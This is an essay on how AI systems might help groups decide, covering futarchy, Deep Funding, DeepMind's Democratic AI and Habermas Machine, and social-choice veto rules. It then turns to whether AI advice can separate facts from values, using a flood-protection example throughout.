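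AI systems are therefore good enough to trade in these markets, but their scores come from questions whose answers eventually become known. Futarchy also needs a forecast for the option the town rejects, and nobody can score that forecast because the town never tries the option. The best available evidence would be a record of forecasts from many towns that faced similar choices and chose differently.

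### Buterin's engine and steering wheel

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discussed futarchy in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (February 2025). He wants people to give a small amount of carefully considered information, perhaps only a few hundred bits, and AI systems to make a very large number of decisions that fit that information as closely as possible.

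The easiest way to do this would be to write the group's instructions into one AI system's prompt and give it control of the treasury. Buterin expects many groups to do so and thinks it will often be good enough. He rejects it for long-lasting institutions because they need rules that people on all sides can accept as fair. Such rules should be simple, open for anyone to inspect, and rarely changed, and they should not favour particular people or outcomes. Buterin thinks a language model meets none of these conditions. Its training biases it towards particular people and outcomes, nobody can work out its reasoning by reading its billions of parameters, and the group would have to replace it every few months as better models appeared.

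He would keep the rules simple and let rival AI systems compete under them. This relies on answers being easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku that can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In futarchy, traders do the hard work of predicting how a policy will affect the metric, and people only have to measure the metric later. The group doesn't need to know whether a trader is a person, an AI system or both.

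Buterin's other mechanism, distilled human judgement, is for cases with far more questions than people can answer. He imagines a million questions and a jury that carefully answers perhaps a hundred of them. Anyone may submit a full list of answers, usually with the help of AI. The organisers compare each list with the jury's answers and use the list, or combination of lists, that best matches them. Nobody outside the jury knows in advance which questions it will answer, so competitors have to try to answer all of them well.

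The river town could use this to share out grants for protecting 2,000 houses. Jurors might find it hard to say what percentage of the money one house deserves, so the town asks them to compare two houses and say how many times more one deserves than the other. If a juror says that house B deserves $c$ times as much as house A, and a list gives them shares $w_B$ and $w_A$, the list's score on that answer is

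$$\left(\ln \frac{w_B}{w_A} - \ln c\right)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose the juror says that B deserves four times as much as A. A list that gives B twice as much scores $(\ln 2 - \ln 4)^2 \approx 0.48$. A list that gives B five times as much fits better, with a score of $(\ln 5 - \ln 4)^2 \approx 0.05$. A list that gives B eight times as much also scores 0.48, because the logarithms make the score depend on proportions, so doubling the juror's ratio counts as much as halving it.

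Distilled human judgement keeps people in charge of the standard but, unlike futarchy, doesn't separate their values from their beliefs. When a juror says that one house deserves four times as much as another, the answer mixes a prediction about flooding with a value judgement about who ought to get help. The AI systems predict what the jury would say, so if jurors wrongly believe that brick houses never flood, a list that repeats the mistake will score better than one that corrects it. In futarchy, a trader who knew better would make money from that mistake.

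### What happened in Deep Funding

Deep Funding applies distilled human judgement to a real budget. Ethereum depends on thousands of pieces of open-source software, many written by people who earn little or nothing from the work. Deep Funding asks jurors which of two software projects is more valuable and by how much, then uses AI models to work out each project's share of the budget.

kronosapiens (2025), in *deepfunding jury analysis*, studied the first 611 comparisons, which came from 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of core Ethereum projects, they chose the same one 63% of the time. For the more varied software that those projects rely on, they agreed 89% of the time. kronosapiens concludes that the method is ready for wider use, and found little evidence that jurors who thought for longer made better decisions.

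The 63% is less encouraging, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. If each pair has a right answer and jurors find it independently, 63% agreement means that each juror is right only about 75% of the time:

$$0.755^2 + 0.245^2 \approx 0.63$$

The same calculation gives about 94% for the more varied software. These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs. They count only which project a juror preferred, but the score also depends on how many times better the juror thought it was. Small errors in the shares can also move the most money for the core projects.

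*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a full trial in late 2025. Jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects. Thirty competitors submitted lists, and the winning list determined how the money was divided. The organisers also ran a market in which traders bet more than $10,000 on the jury's verdicts. Of ten model builders who got a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers saw this as good news for a system that rewards accuracy, but ten traders are too few to show that the winners had skill.

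A high score doesn't require much knowledge of the software. One entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* used only the jurors' pairwise choices. It gave about 17% of the weight to the collection of proposals for changing Ethereum and 16% to go-ethereum, a program that runs the network. Those shares may be sensible, but they come from jurors' opinions, with no independent evidence of what the software is worth.

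The next round had $350,000 to distribute and used the market to set the shares. The previous winning model helped select the projects by choosing 80 of 201 candidates, some of which the organisers then removed. In a status report, the organisers counted about 500 judgements and only $1,500 in trades. With so little money in the market, a project could gain thousands of dollars by modestly pushing up its own price. The organisers reply that such a push is an opportunity for other traders, but this is true only if enough of them are paying attention. The organisers also acknowledge that the amount of money they put in to keep the market running influences the final shares too much.

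Some traders also faced weak penalties for bad predictions. Under the subsidy scheme, model builders keep any profit they make with borrowed money and return only what is left if they lose. That brings in people who couldn't otherwise afford to trade, but it removes much of the discipline that Hanson expects betting to provide.

People still controlled the standard, but a committee of three decided which jurors' judgements were well enough reasoned to count. The organisers say this committee holds significant power and have asked for advice on how to design it. A separate Gitcoin contest for AI models raised a similar problem. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik backs Gitcoin Deep Funding after GG23 challenge win*, the contest's organisers hadn't settled how to choose between competing lists without favouring people they know.

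The AI side also began to influence the jury. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, the developer of a voting app for jurors describes creating AI-based weights to help them vote. One competitor, Anas, noted in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that the jury app already filled in suggested weights, and guessed that most jurors would change only a few. Anas therefore treated the suggestions as the best available guide to the jury's answers. If the guess was right, a model could score well by copying the suggestions, and the jury's approval would mainly show that jurors had left the suggestions unchanged. Asking jurors for their own weights before showing them any would be a simple way to prevent this, though it would take more of their time.

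Gasquez, a participant, argues in *Deep Funding* that the project has a more basic problem, because nothing tests whether its shares are any good once it has set them. He asks why the project doesn't use the jurors' comparisons to reward projects directly, and wants predictions that could turn out false. The contest held back some of the jury's answers, but that tests only whether a model can predict jurors. To test the shares, the organisers could fund some projects by the AI-generated list and similar ones through an ordinary grants committee, then check a few years later which group's software was still well maintained.

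## How do AI systems produce and rank options for a group?

Deep Funding gave its AI models a list of software projects and asked them only to divide the money. A town that wants flood protection has no such list, so someone has to come up with the options first. Researchers have built several AI systems that do this. In the best-studied ones, the researchers set the objective, and participants supplied opinions and votes.

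### Democratic AI

An early example comes from DeepMind, Google's AI company. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money, then asked people to vote between that rule and rules designed by humans. The system, which was not a language model, learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and shifts towards those that score higher.

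People played an investment game in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" shared it out according to a rule. If the referee splits the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, although the group gets 1.6, so everyone is tempted to let the others contribute.

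The AI system competed against three standard rules. If the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each of the others puts in both of their coins, the fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6.

| Rule | Basis for each player's share | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

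The AI-designed rule was closest to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins.

Training required far more games than people could play, so the researchers used records from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks that imitated human players. Each imitation player tended to vote for whichever rule had paid it more relative to its starting coins. The AI system searched for the sharing rule that would win the most simulated votes.

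New human players then tried the AI-designed rule and a rival for ten rounds each, and voted on which to play again for money. The AI-designed rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who were former players with about an hour of training and were paid £2 for every vote they won.

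The researchers fixed the aim as winning as many votes as possible so that they wouldn't have to decide for the players how to share the money. The players didn't state weights either. They played ten rounds under each of two rules and picked the one they preferred. This avoids much of Brennan's worry about voters who can't judge results, but it works only when a policy can be tried quickly and cheaply. The river town can't test a wall and a wetland through ten floods each before it votes.

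An AI system that maximises votes may also sacrifice a minority's interests. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding protections to the objective, much as laws protect minorities from majorities. They present the method as a way to develop policies, which elected representatives would then put into practice.

### Predicting how people will react

The same experiments offer some evidence about how well AI can predict the effects of a policy, including counterintuitive ones. The researchers trained a second system with simulated players who maximised their own earnings instead of imitating real people. When players started with unequal amounts, this system's rule paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who made up a majority of the four voters. But the richest human player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost out too. Among 736 people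 who tried both AI-designed rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations of real players. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well.

*Deep mechanism design*, a later paper by members of the same group, discusses the surprising finding that the AI-designed rule won more votes than the libertarian rule. If players start out equal, are perfectly rational and know the rules, they can't do better than the libertarian rule, under which they all contribute everything and get it back with 60% growth. The AI-designed rule paid people even more for contributing. This probably helped because real players have to discover how a rule works, and the extra reward helps them learn faster.

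So an AI system with enough data on how people behave can find effects that a simple theory of self-interest misses. The researchers had thousands of records from one game and could run it again to check. But a town planning a buyout might have records from only a handful of other towns. A system that reasoned mainly from theory could overlook, for example, owners who put off repairs because they expect the town to buy their houses.

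### The Habermas Machine

Language models made it possible for AI to write options in ordinary words. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It answers questions such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" with "group statements", short texts meant to express what the members of a group can agree on.

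1. About five people each write a short paragraph in private, giving their opinion and usually their reasons.
2. A language model drafts a batch of possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model, called the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a finalist. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several finalists.
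5. The members rank the finalists themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. The members privately write critiques of the winner. The system uses them to draft revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the machine draws 16 drafts for each of the four finalists it shows the members. Members therefore see 4 of the 64 drafts.

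The voting rule, known as the Schulze rule, compares statements two at a time. A statement that would beat every other one head to head wins. Sometimes there is no such statement, because the majorities run in a circle. Suppose nine residents of the river town rank three statements, each in favour of one flood plan:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wall | Buyout | Wetland |
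| 3 | Buyout | Wetland | Wall |
| 2 | Wetland | Wall | Buyout |

The wall beats the buyout by 6 votes to 3, the buyout beats the wetland by 7 to 2, and the wetland beats the wall by 5 to 4. The Schulze rule measures the strength of a chain of wins by its weakest win. The chain from the wall through the buyout to the wetland has a strength of 6, while the wetland's win over the wall has a strength of 5, so the wall ranks above the wetland. The wall also ranks above the buyout, by 6 to 5, and wins. The DeepMind researchers wanted a rule of this kind because it stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

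As with Democratic AI, the researchers set the objective, training the machine to write statements that members would endorse. The AI writes all the statements and decides which ones reach the members, who then make the final choice. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4, which members don't see, raised endorsement more than any other part of the system.

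Its fairness depends on how well the reward model predicts each person's ranking. The model works a little like an AI delegate that votes on each member's behalf, and it may represent people poorly if they write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that members could see the predictions about them and correct any mistakes.

Much of what the Habermas Machine writes is a statement of what the group wants, so it doesn't fit neatly into a division where people supply aims and AI supplies means. For the river town, it might draft "We will pay more for safety, but nobody should have to leave their home against their will." That is an aim with a constraint, and the residents would be choosing among aims that a machine had written. The same design could also draft courses of action. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues discussed having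 such a system propose concrete plans, perhaps including some that no participant had thought of.

### What the trials found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, the researchers put 439 people into groups of six and made one member of each group a mediator. The mediator earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

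The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so this is weak evidence that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were clearer and more informative than the mediators'. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever they saw last, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some late drafts used the critiques and others ignored them. Groups ranked the drafts that used the critiques higher.

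The researchers measured how united each group was by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group that splits four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person moving to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise is about the same as one such move in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

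A comparison set of 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statements, and their scores didn't change. This suggests that mediation did more than expose people to other views. It may not matter much that the mediator was a machine, though, since the group's views converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The results for minorities are mixed. On questions where members disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. The researchers converted the texts into numbers to estimate how much each side contributed. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

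A final trial in 2023 brought together 200 people representative of the UK population for three one-hour online sessions. After deliberating, 75% agreed that the country should try to reduce its prison population, up from 60%, and 51% wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter, up from 39%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers tested whether a slant in the machine's statements could explain the shifts and found no evidence that it did.

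None of this shows that the groups reached better conclusions. The online assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. If five residents all believe that flood walls never fail, it will probably write a statement that favours the wall and that all five are happy to sign.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design contains a narrow idea of democracy, one that overvalues agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people's role to writing and grading opinions. Group members never speak to one another. Palomo Hernández adds that the AI system sets the political agenda, because a language model drafted the questions for discussion.

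The point about the agenda is overstated. The researchers gave the model example questions and vetted the questions it wrote, and they chose the online assembly's topics from ones that earlier participants had rated as important. A town using the machine could ask its own question. Still, the participants didn't choose the questions, and whoever does has some power over the agenda.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks that AI can help people deliberate but doubts that a machine should generate consensus. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the kind of discussion that ought to guide deliberation, and never held that deliberation should aim at it. If that is right, training a machine to maximise endorsement reverses Habermas's theory by making consensus the goal.

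A practical worry is that a statement can win wide endorsement by being vague. All the residents of the river town might endorse "We want to be safe at a fair price", which doesn't help them choose between the wall and the wetland. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that larger groups might get short, bland statements, although the small groups in their experiments got informative ones.

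Their 2026 paper offers a partial answer, although it doesn't respond to either critic by name and they first presented it in April 2025, before the critiques appeared. Common ground can be a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which gives the group an agenda for a later vote or negotiation. The researchers also want people to treat the machine's statements as proposals they can criticise, change or reject. They concede that people who never meet may miss the trust and empathy that come from talking face to face, but note that private mediation protects people from social pressure.

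Statements that clearly describe members' differences would address most of the worry about hidden disagreement, if the machine wrote them reliably. But it was trained to write statements that members endorse, so it would describe their differences clearly only when members happened to endorse such a description. A town could ask for that description directly and have members on each side check that it states their position correctly.

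It is also unclear why people preferred the machine's statements. In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they think this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as how the machine ranks statements. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, so telling some groups that a person had written them would help test the idea.

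### Do the drafts represent the group?

People can rank only the statements they are given. The designers of the Habermas Machine prevented exact repeats among its drafts but did nothing else to make them diverse. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that voters could feel poorly represented by the statements even if the count was perfectly fair.

Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, have tried to provide guarantees. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding a small set of statements that together represent a population. Suppose five statements must represent 100 residents, with each statement standing for 20 of them. An AI system looks for the statement that some group of 20 would all rate as highly as possible, assigns those residents to it, and repeats the search with the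 remaining 80. The result protects any 20 residents who share a view. If all 20 rate their assigned statements below some level, there is no unused statement that all of them would rate at or above that level.

The proof assumes "perfect queries", meaning that the model always finds the best statement it is asked for and correctly predicts how much each person would like it. A real model may fail at both. If 20 residents would love a plan to raise their houses on stilts but the model never generates that plan, the proof's guarantee does not protect them. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended the approach with a working system called PROSE.

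Chooi and colleagues return to finding a single statement. They think the Schulze rule is a poor choice for finding common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. For example, a model might write 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insult best, and everyone treats the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins.

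They propose giving every group of voters a right of veto in proportion to its size, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. For example, 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. There is no limit to the number of possible statements, so the researchers measure these percentages by how often the model would write each kind. A group $T$ out of $n$ voters can block a statement if everyone in $T$ prefers every statement in some set $S$ to it, and

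$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu(S)$ is the probability that the model writes a statement from $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, any minority larger than 1% could block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99% of statements. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, there is always at least one statement that no group can block.

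This protects minorities from fringe statements, but it makes their rights depend on what the model tends to write. Suppose the river town's model argues for the wall in 80% of its statements, the wetland in 15% and the buyout in 5%, and that residents treat all statements for the same plan as equally good.

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | Buyout | Wall | Wetland |
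| 6 | Wall | Wetland | Buyout |

With no allowance for error, the 94 residents can't block the wall, because they would have to prefer more than 6% of the model's statements to it and buyout statements make up only 5%. The other six residents can block the buyout, because they prefer 95% of the statements to it and need only a little more than 94%. The 94 can easily block the wetland. The wall is therefore the only option that no group can block, although nearly everyone would rather have the buyout.

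Suppose instead that the model picks residents at random and writes in favour of each one's first choice. Then 94% of the statements favour the buyout and 6% favour the wall, and only the buyout survives. The residents' preferences are the same in both cases. Chooi and colleagues recognise that the mix of statements has to be broadly acceptable to voters. Among other things, they suggest having the model write from the point of view of randomly chosen voters, which helps if the model can portray those voters accurately.

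Their method for finding a statement that survives starts by drawing a large batch of statements. A randomly chosen voter picks the one they like least, which is deleted, and this repeats with new random voters until one statement is left. The size of the batch doesn't depend on the size of the town, but with an allowance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 statements. The first voter would have to find the one they like least among all of them. The researchers show how to replace this with choices between two statements, but that takes many more questions. A town would probably need AI models to answer on residents' behalf.

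Voting methods may need only a small sample of voters and statements to choose well. The researchers simulated 100 voters and 100 statements on each of six topics, and gave each voting method only 20 of each. They scored each chosen statement by the smallest allowance at which no group of voters could block it, so lower scores are better and zero is ideal. On abortion, a method based on vetoes scored 0.0008 on average, the Schulze rule scored 0.011, and a randomly chosen statement scored 0.061.

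They also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement itself. Given only the topic, the model scored 0.010 on abortion, about as well as the Schulze rule. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, its score on abortion worsened to 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the voters improved its score to 0.11, while the veto method stayed close to zero. On healthcare, the model's statements still beat the random choice comfortably.

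Language models played the voters in these tests, so the results can't show how real conservatives would react. They do show that what a model presents as common ground can suit a mixed population but not a particular town. Letting residents add their own statements before voting would reduce this risk under any voting rule.

### From experiments to government

The Habermas Machine has worked with groups of about five. For a town of 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 splitting residents into 100 groups of ten. The machine would find common ground within each group, then within each cluster of ten groups, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which would be much easier than checking a summary of 1,000 opinions.

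A scattered minority could lose its influence this way. If 30% of residents want the buyout and the town assigns people to groups at random, buyout supporters will be a majority in only about 5 of the 100 groups. If each group's statement followed its majority, support for the buyout would almost disappear from the statements after the first stage. The machine has given minorities some weight in small groups, which suggests that the loss would be less severe, but nobody has shown that this weight would last through three stages.

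Governments already use formulas to rank people after the public has helped set the weights. In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating kidneys took into account how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted an algorithm that weighs ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. Because the process took 20 years, Tessler and colleagues used it in 2026 to show why faster deliberation would be valuable.

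A machine that drafts statements in seconds could speed up parts of such a consultation, but patients would have much more at stake than volunteers in an experiment. The Habermas Machine relies on people reporting their opinions sincerely, and someone who learned how it responds could exaggerate or misstate a view to shift the group's statement in their favor. Its designers don't yet know how often people would do this if the result decided who got a kidney, or how well the machine would work if they did.

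## Can facts be separated from values in advice?

The kidney formula combines predictions about patients with judgements about which patients should come first. Doctors can supply the predictions and leave the judgements to the public only if people can tell the predictions from the judgements. The same goes for an AI system that advises a town. If its forecasts and descriptions contain hidden judgements about what matters, the residents have set only some of the aims.

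### The case for separation

The philosopher David Hume held that premises about what is the case can't alone establish what ought to be. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, gives the usual short form, "No ought from an is", but attacks the sharp division between facts and values that later philosophers based on it. A forecast that forty houses will flood isn't enough to conclude that the river town ought to build a wall. The town also needs a premise about values, such as "we ought to keep those houses dry, even at this price". Two residents who disagree about the wall can then check whether they disagree about the forecast or the value premise.

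Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, based his 1947 theory of administration on the distinction between facts and values. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994) explains that Simon thought every decision in an organisation rests on both factual and value premises. He defined values as "ought's, however certain" and facts as "is'es, however conjectural". A wild guess about rainfall in 2090 is therefore a factual premise, and "cruelty is wrong" is a value premise even if nobody doubts it. In one of his examples, a park foreman chooses between cutting grass, planting and mending roads. The value premises are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation set by lawmakers and society, while the factual premises are budgets, work methods and unit costs.

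Simon admitted that dividing a decision into means and ends doesn't fully separate facts from values, because most ends are also means to something else. Suppose the river town tells an engineer to keep the river below four metres. That is the engineer's end, but it rests on the factual assumption that houses stay dry if the river stays below that level. Simon preferred to list the options, work out the consequences of each, and only then compare the consequences by how much people value them. The river town's table of scores follows the same order. This approach relies on people knowing what they value, which is a separate problem.

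He also warned that efficiency, or getting the most for a given cost, doesn't determine how to compare different kinds of results. A town that asks only for the most efficient flood plan leaves the AI system to decide how much weight to give each kind of result.

### How sure is sure enough?

Simon's distinction between facts and values works well for premises. But a council usually receives advice as conclusions, such as "the lower streets are not at risk", and these are harder to classify as one or the other.

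Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't accept or reject hypotheses without making value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought the usual arguments for his conclusion, that scientists choose which problems to study and have personal biases, were weak because the choice comes before the research and the biases are faults to correct.

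Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim that the evidence doesn't prove. A little algebra shows how it works. Let $p$ be the probability of a flood that a wall would stop. Let $C_1$ be the cost of acting needlessly, which means building the wall when no flood comes. Let $C_2$ be the cost of failing to act, which means having no wall when the flood does come. Both costs are measured against having made the right choice, and they include everything people care about, not only money. The expected cost of building is $(1-p)C_1$, and the expected cost of not building is $pC_2$. The town should build if

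$$pC_2 > (1-p)C_1, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > p^* = \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

Suppose two towns on the same river have the same number of houses at risk and could build the same wall. People in the first town think an unprotected flood would be nine times as bad as a needless wall, so their threshold $p^*$ is 0.1. People in the second think the two mistakes would be equally bad, so their threshold is 0.5. If the probability of a flood is 0.2, the first town should build the wall and the second shouldn't. An AI system that told both towns "the risk is too low to act on" would be wrong for the first, however good its forecast was.

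Rudner found the same choice in statistical tests. Researchers decide beforehand what rate of false alarms they will tolerate, often 5%, and Rudner quoted a textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the customary figures. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

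Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes philosophers' standard way of keeping values out of science, which was to distinguish the discovery of ideas from their justification. Culture and politics might influence which ideas occur to a scientist, but only reason and evidence would decide whether the ideas were justified. The argument from inductive risk matters because it brings values into justification as well.

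Value judgments can also arise long before the final conclusion. Suppose an old river gauge recorded an extraordinary flood in 1921. If the reading is genuine and the analyst throws it out, the forecast will be too low. If the gauge was faulty and the analyst keeps the reading, the town may pay for a wall it doesn't need. The analyst has to decide how to treat the reading, and the council may never hear about that decision.

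### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values, and concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept any, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict on the vaccine can suit both. If the scientist reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

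Rudner had already answered this proposal. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. Other difficulties he saw were that scientists would need a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis more or less probable, and that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, without giving their probability.

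Rudner's answer matters more in practice when the probability is close to the threshold. If the adviser says 0.2 and a better analysis would have given 0.3, neither of the two towns above makes a mistake, because both figures lie between their thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. But a town with a threshold of 0.25 would wrongly go without its wall. So the adviser should report a range, and the town should check whether its choice would change within that range.

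Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that people who advise governments have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must give their results. For example, an adviser who has to call a risk low, medium or high must round it up or down, and it makes sense to round towards the less harmful error. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Douglas and others who endorse Rudner's conclusion haven't refuted Jeffrey or the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that deciding how to act presupposes value judgements but deciding what to believe doesn't.

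An AI adviser can follow Jeffrey further than a human expert because it has time to give a probability for every possible flood height and work out each resident's threshold. It can also make the forecast twice, with and without the 1921 gauge reading, and report both. This removes much of the practical pressure to round, which Steele's argument depends on.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system in which several language models debate a question. Each model assigns a degree of belief between 0 and 1 to every definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim it uses. No claim may have a higher degree of belief than its weakest support, so if another model discredits a piece of evidence, the degree of belief in the claims that rest on it falls too.

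The system also shows why the numbers themselves need scrutiny. By default, the strength of a model's main conclusion is

$$\bar{s} \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of claims supporting it and $\bar{s}$ is their average strength. A conclusion that rests on one certain claim scores only 0.5, and one that rests on four certain claims scores 0.8. This may be a sensible way to reward broad arguments, but it isn't a probability that a town could compare with its threshold. Jeffrey noticed a similar problem in the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to calculate by logic how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap had many possible formulas and described choosing one as a practical decision.

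A town also needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that floods forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Giovannelli and Kent note that language models tend to grow more confident during a debate instead of better calibrated. The recent forecasting contests are more encouraging, but they test short questions with clear answers, not fifty-year floods.

Even a perfectly calibrated system can't mention everything. A flood wall could fail in thousands of unlikely ways, and a report that listed them all would be useless. If the system leaves out a one-in-a-thousand chance that the wall collapses onto a school, it treats that chance as too small to matter. The town can set a rule in advance, such as requiring the system to report anything with at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing someone. The system then applies the town's judgement instead of its own, at least to the dangers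 it identifies.

### Words that describe and judge

An engineer who calls a wall "safe" describes how it is likely to perform and judges that to be good enough. Applying words such as "cruel", "brave" and "rude" also seems to involve both description and evaluation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Philosophers call such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which convey little about what a thing is like.

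Putnam uses the word "cruel" to attack the idea that every statement is either a fact or a value judgement. If you say that your child's teacher is very cruel, you have criticised him, and you can't add that he is a very good teacher without explaining yourself. But a historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked several rebellions is using the word to describe the king and help explain what happened.

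One reply is that "cruel" can be split into a description, such as "causes deep suffering", and a negative attitude towards it. The philosopher R. M. Hare seemed to favour this view. Putnam answers that nobody can supply the description without using "cruel" or a synonym. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they weren't usually being cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel without causing obvious pain. Putnam concludes that to apply the word well, you need to be able to imagine the point of view of people who use it to condemn things.

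Hare treated "rude" as a purely factual word. He cited a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face, then cheerfully agreed with the teacher that hitting him was rude. Putnam thinks the boy could have meant that rudeness is bad but that his classmate deserved it. "It is sometimes right to be rude" is worth saying, unlike "it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant," only because rudeness normally counts against an action.

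The philosopher John Dupré gives an example closer to public policy, the statement that the United States is a violent country. He argues that it isn't clearly either a statement of fact or a value judgement. The usual reply is that the statistics on violence are the fact and disapproving of them is the value judgement, since someone could accept the statistics and still admire the country's rugged independence. Dupré answers that this distinction doesn't show which category the original statement belongs in.

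Putnam and Dupré are persuasive about ordinary language, but a town only needs substitutes that are good enough for the decision, not a perfect translation of every word. Instead of calling the wall safe, the AI system can report that water will come over it about once in 200 years, and the residents can decide whether that is safe. Anyone who thinks the number leaves something out can ask for another, such as how many people would be asleep on the lower streets.

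This works less well for "cruel". Suppose the residents ask for a buyout plan that isn't cruel to older people, and the system turns this into "move nobody over 75". The plan might move everyone on a street except an 80-year-old widow. It would obey the rule, but most residents would call it cruel as soon as they saw it. For words like this, the town should keep the original word in its instructions and have people check the plans against it.

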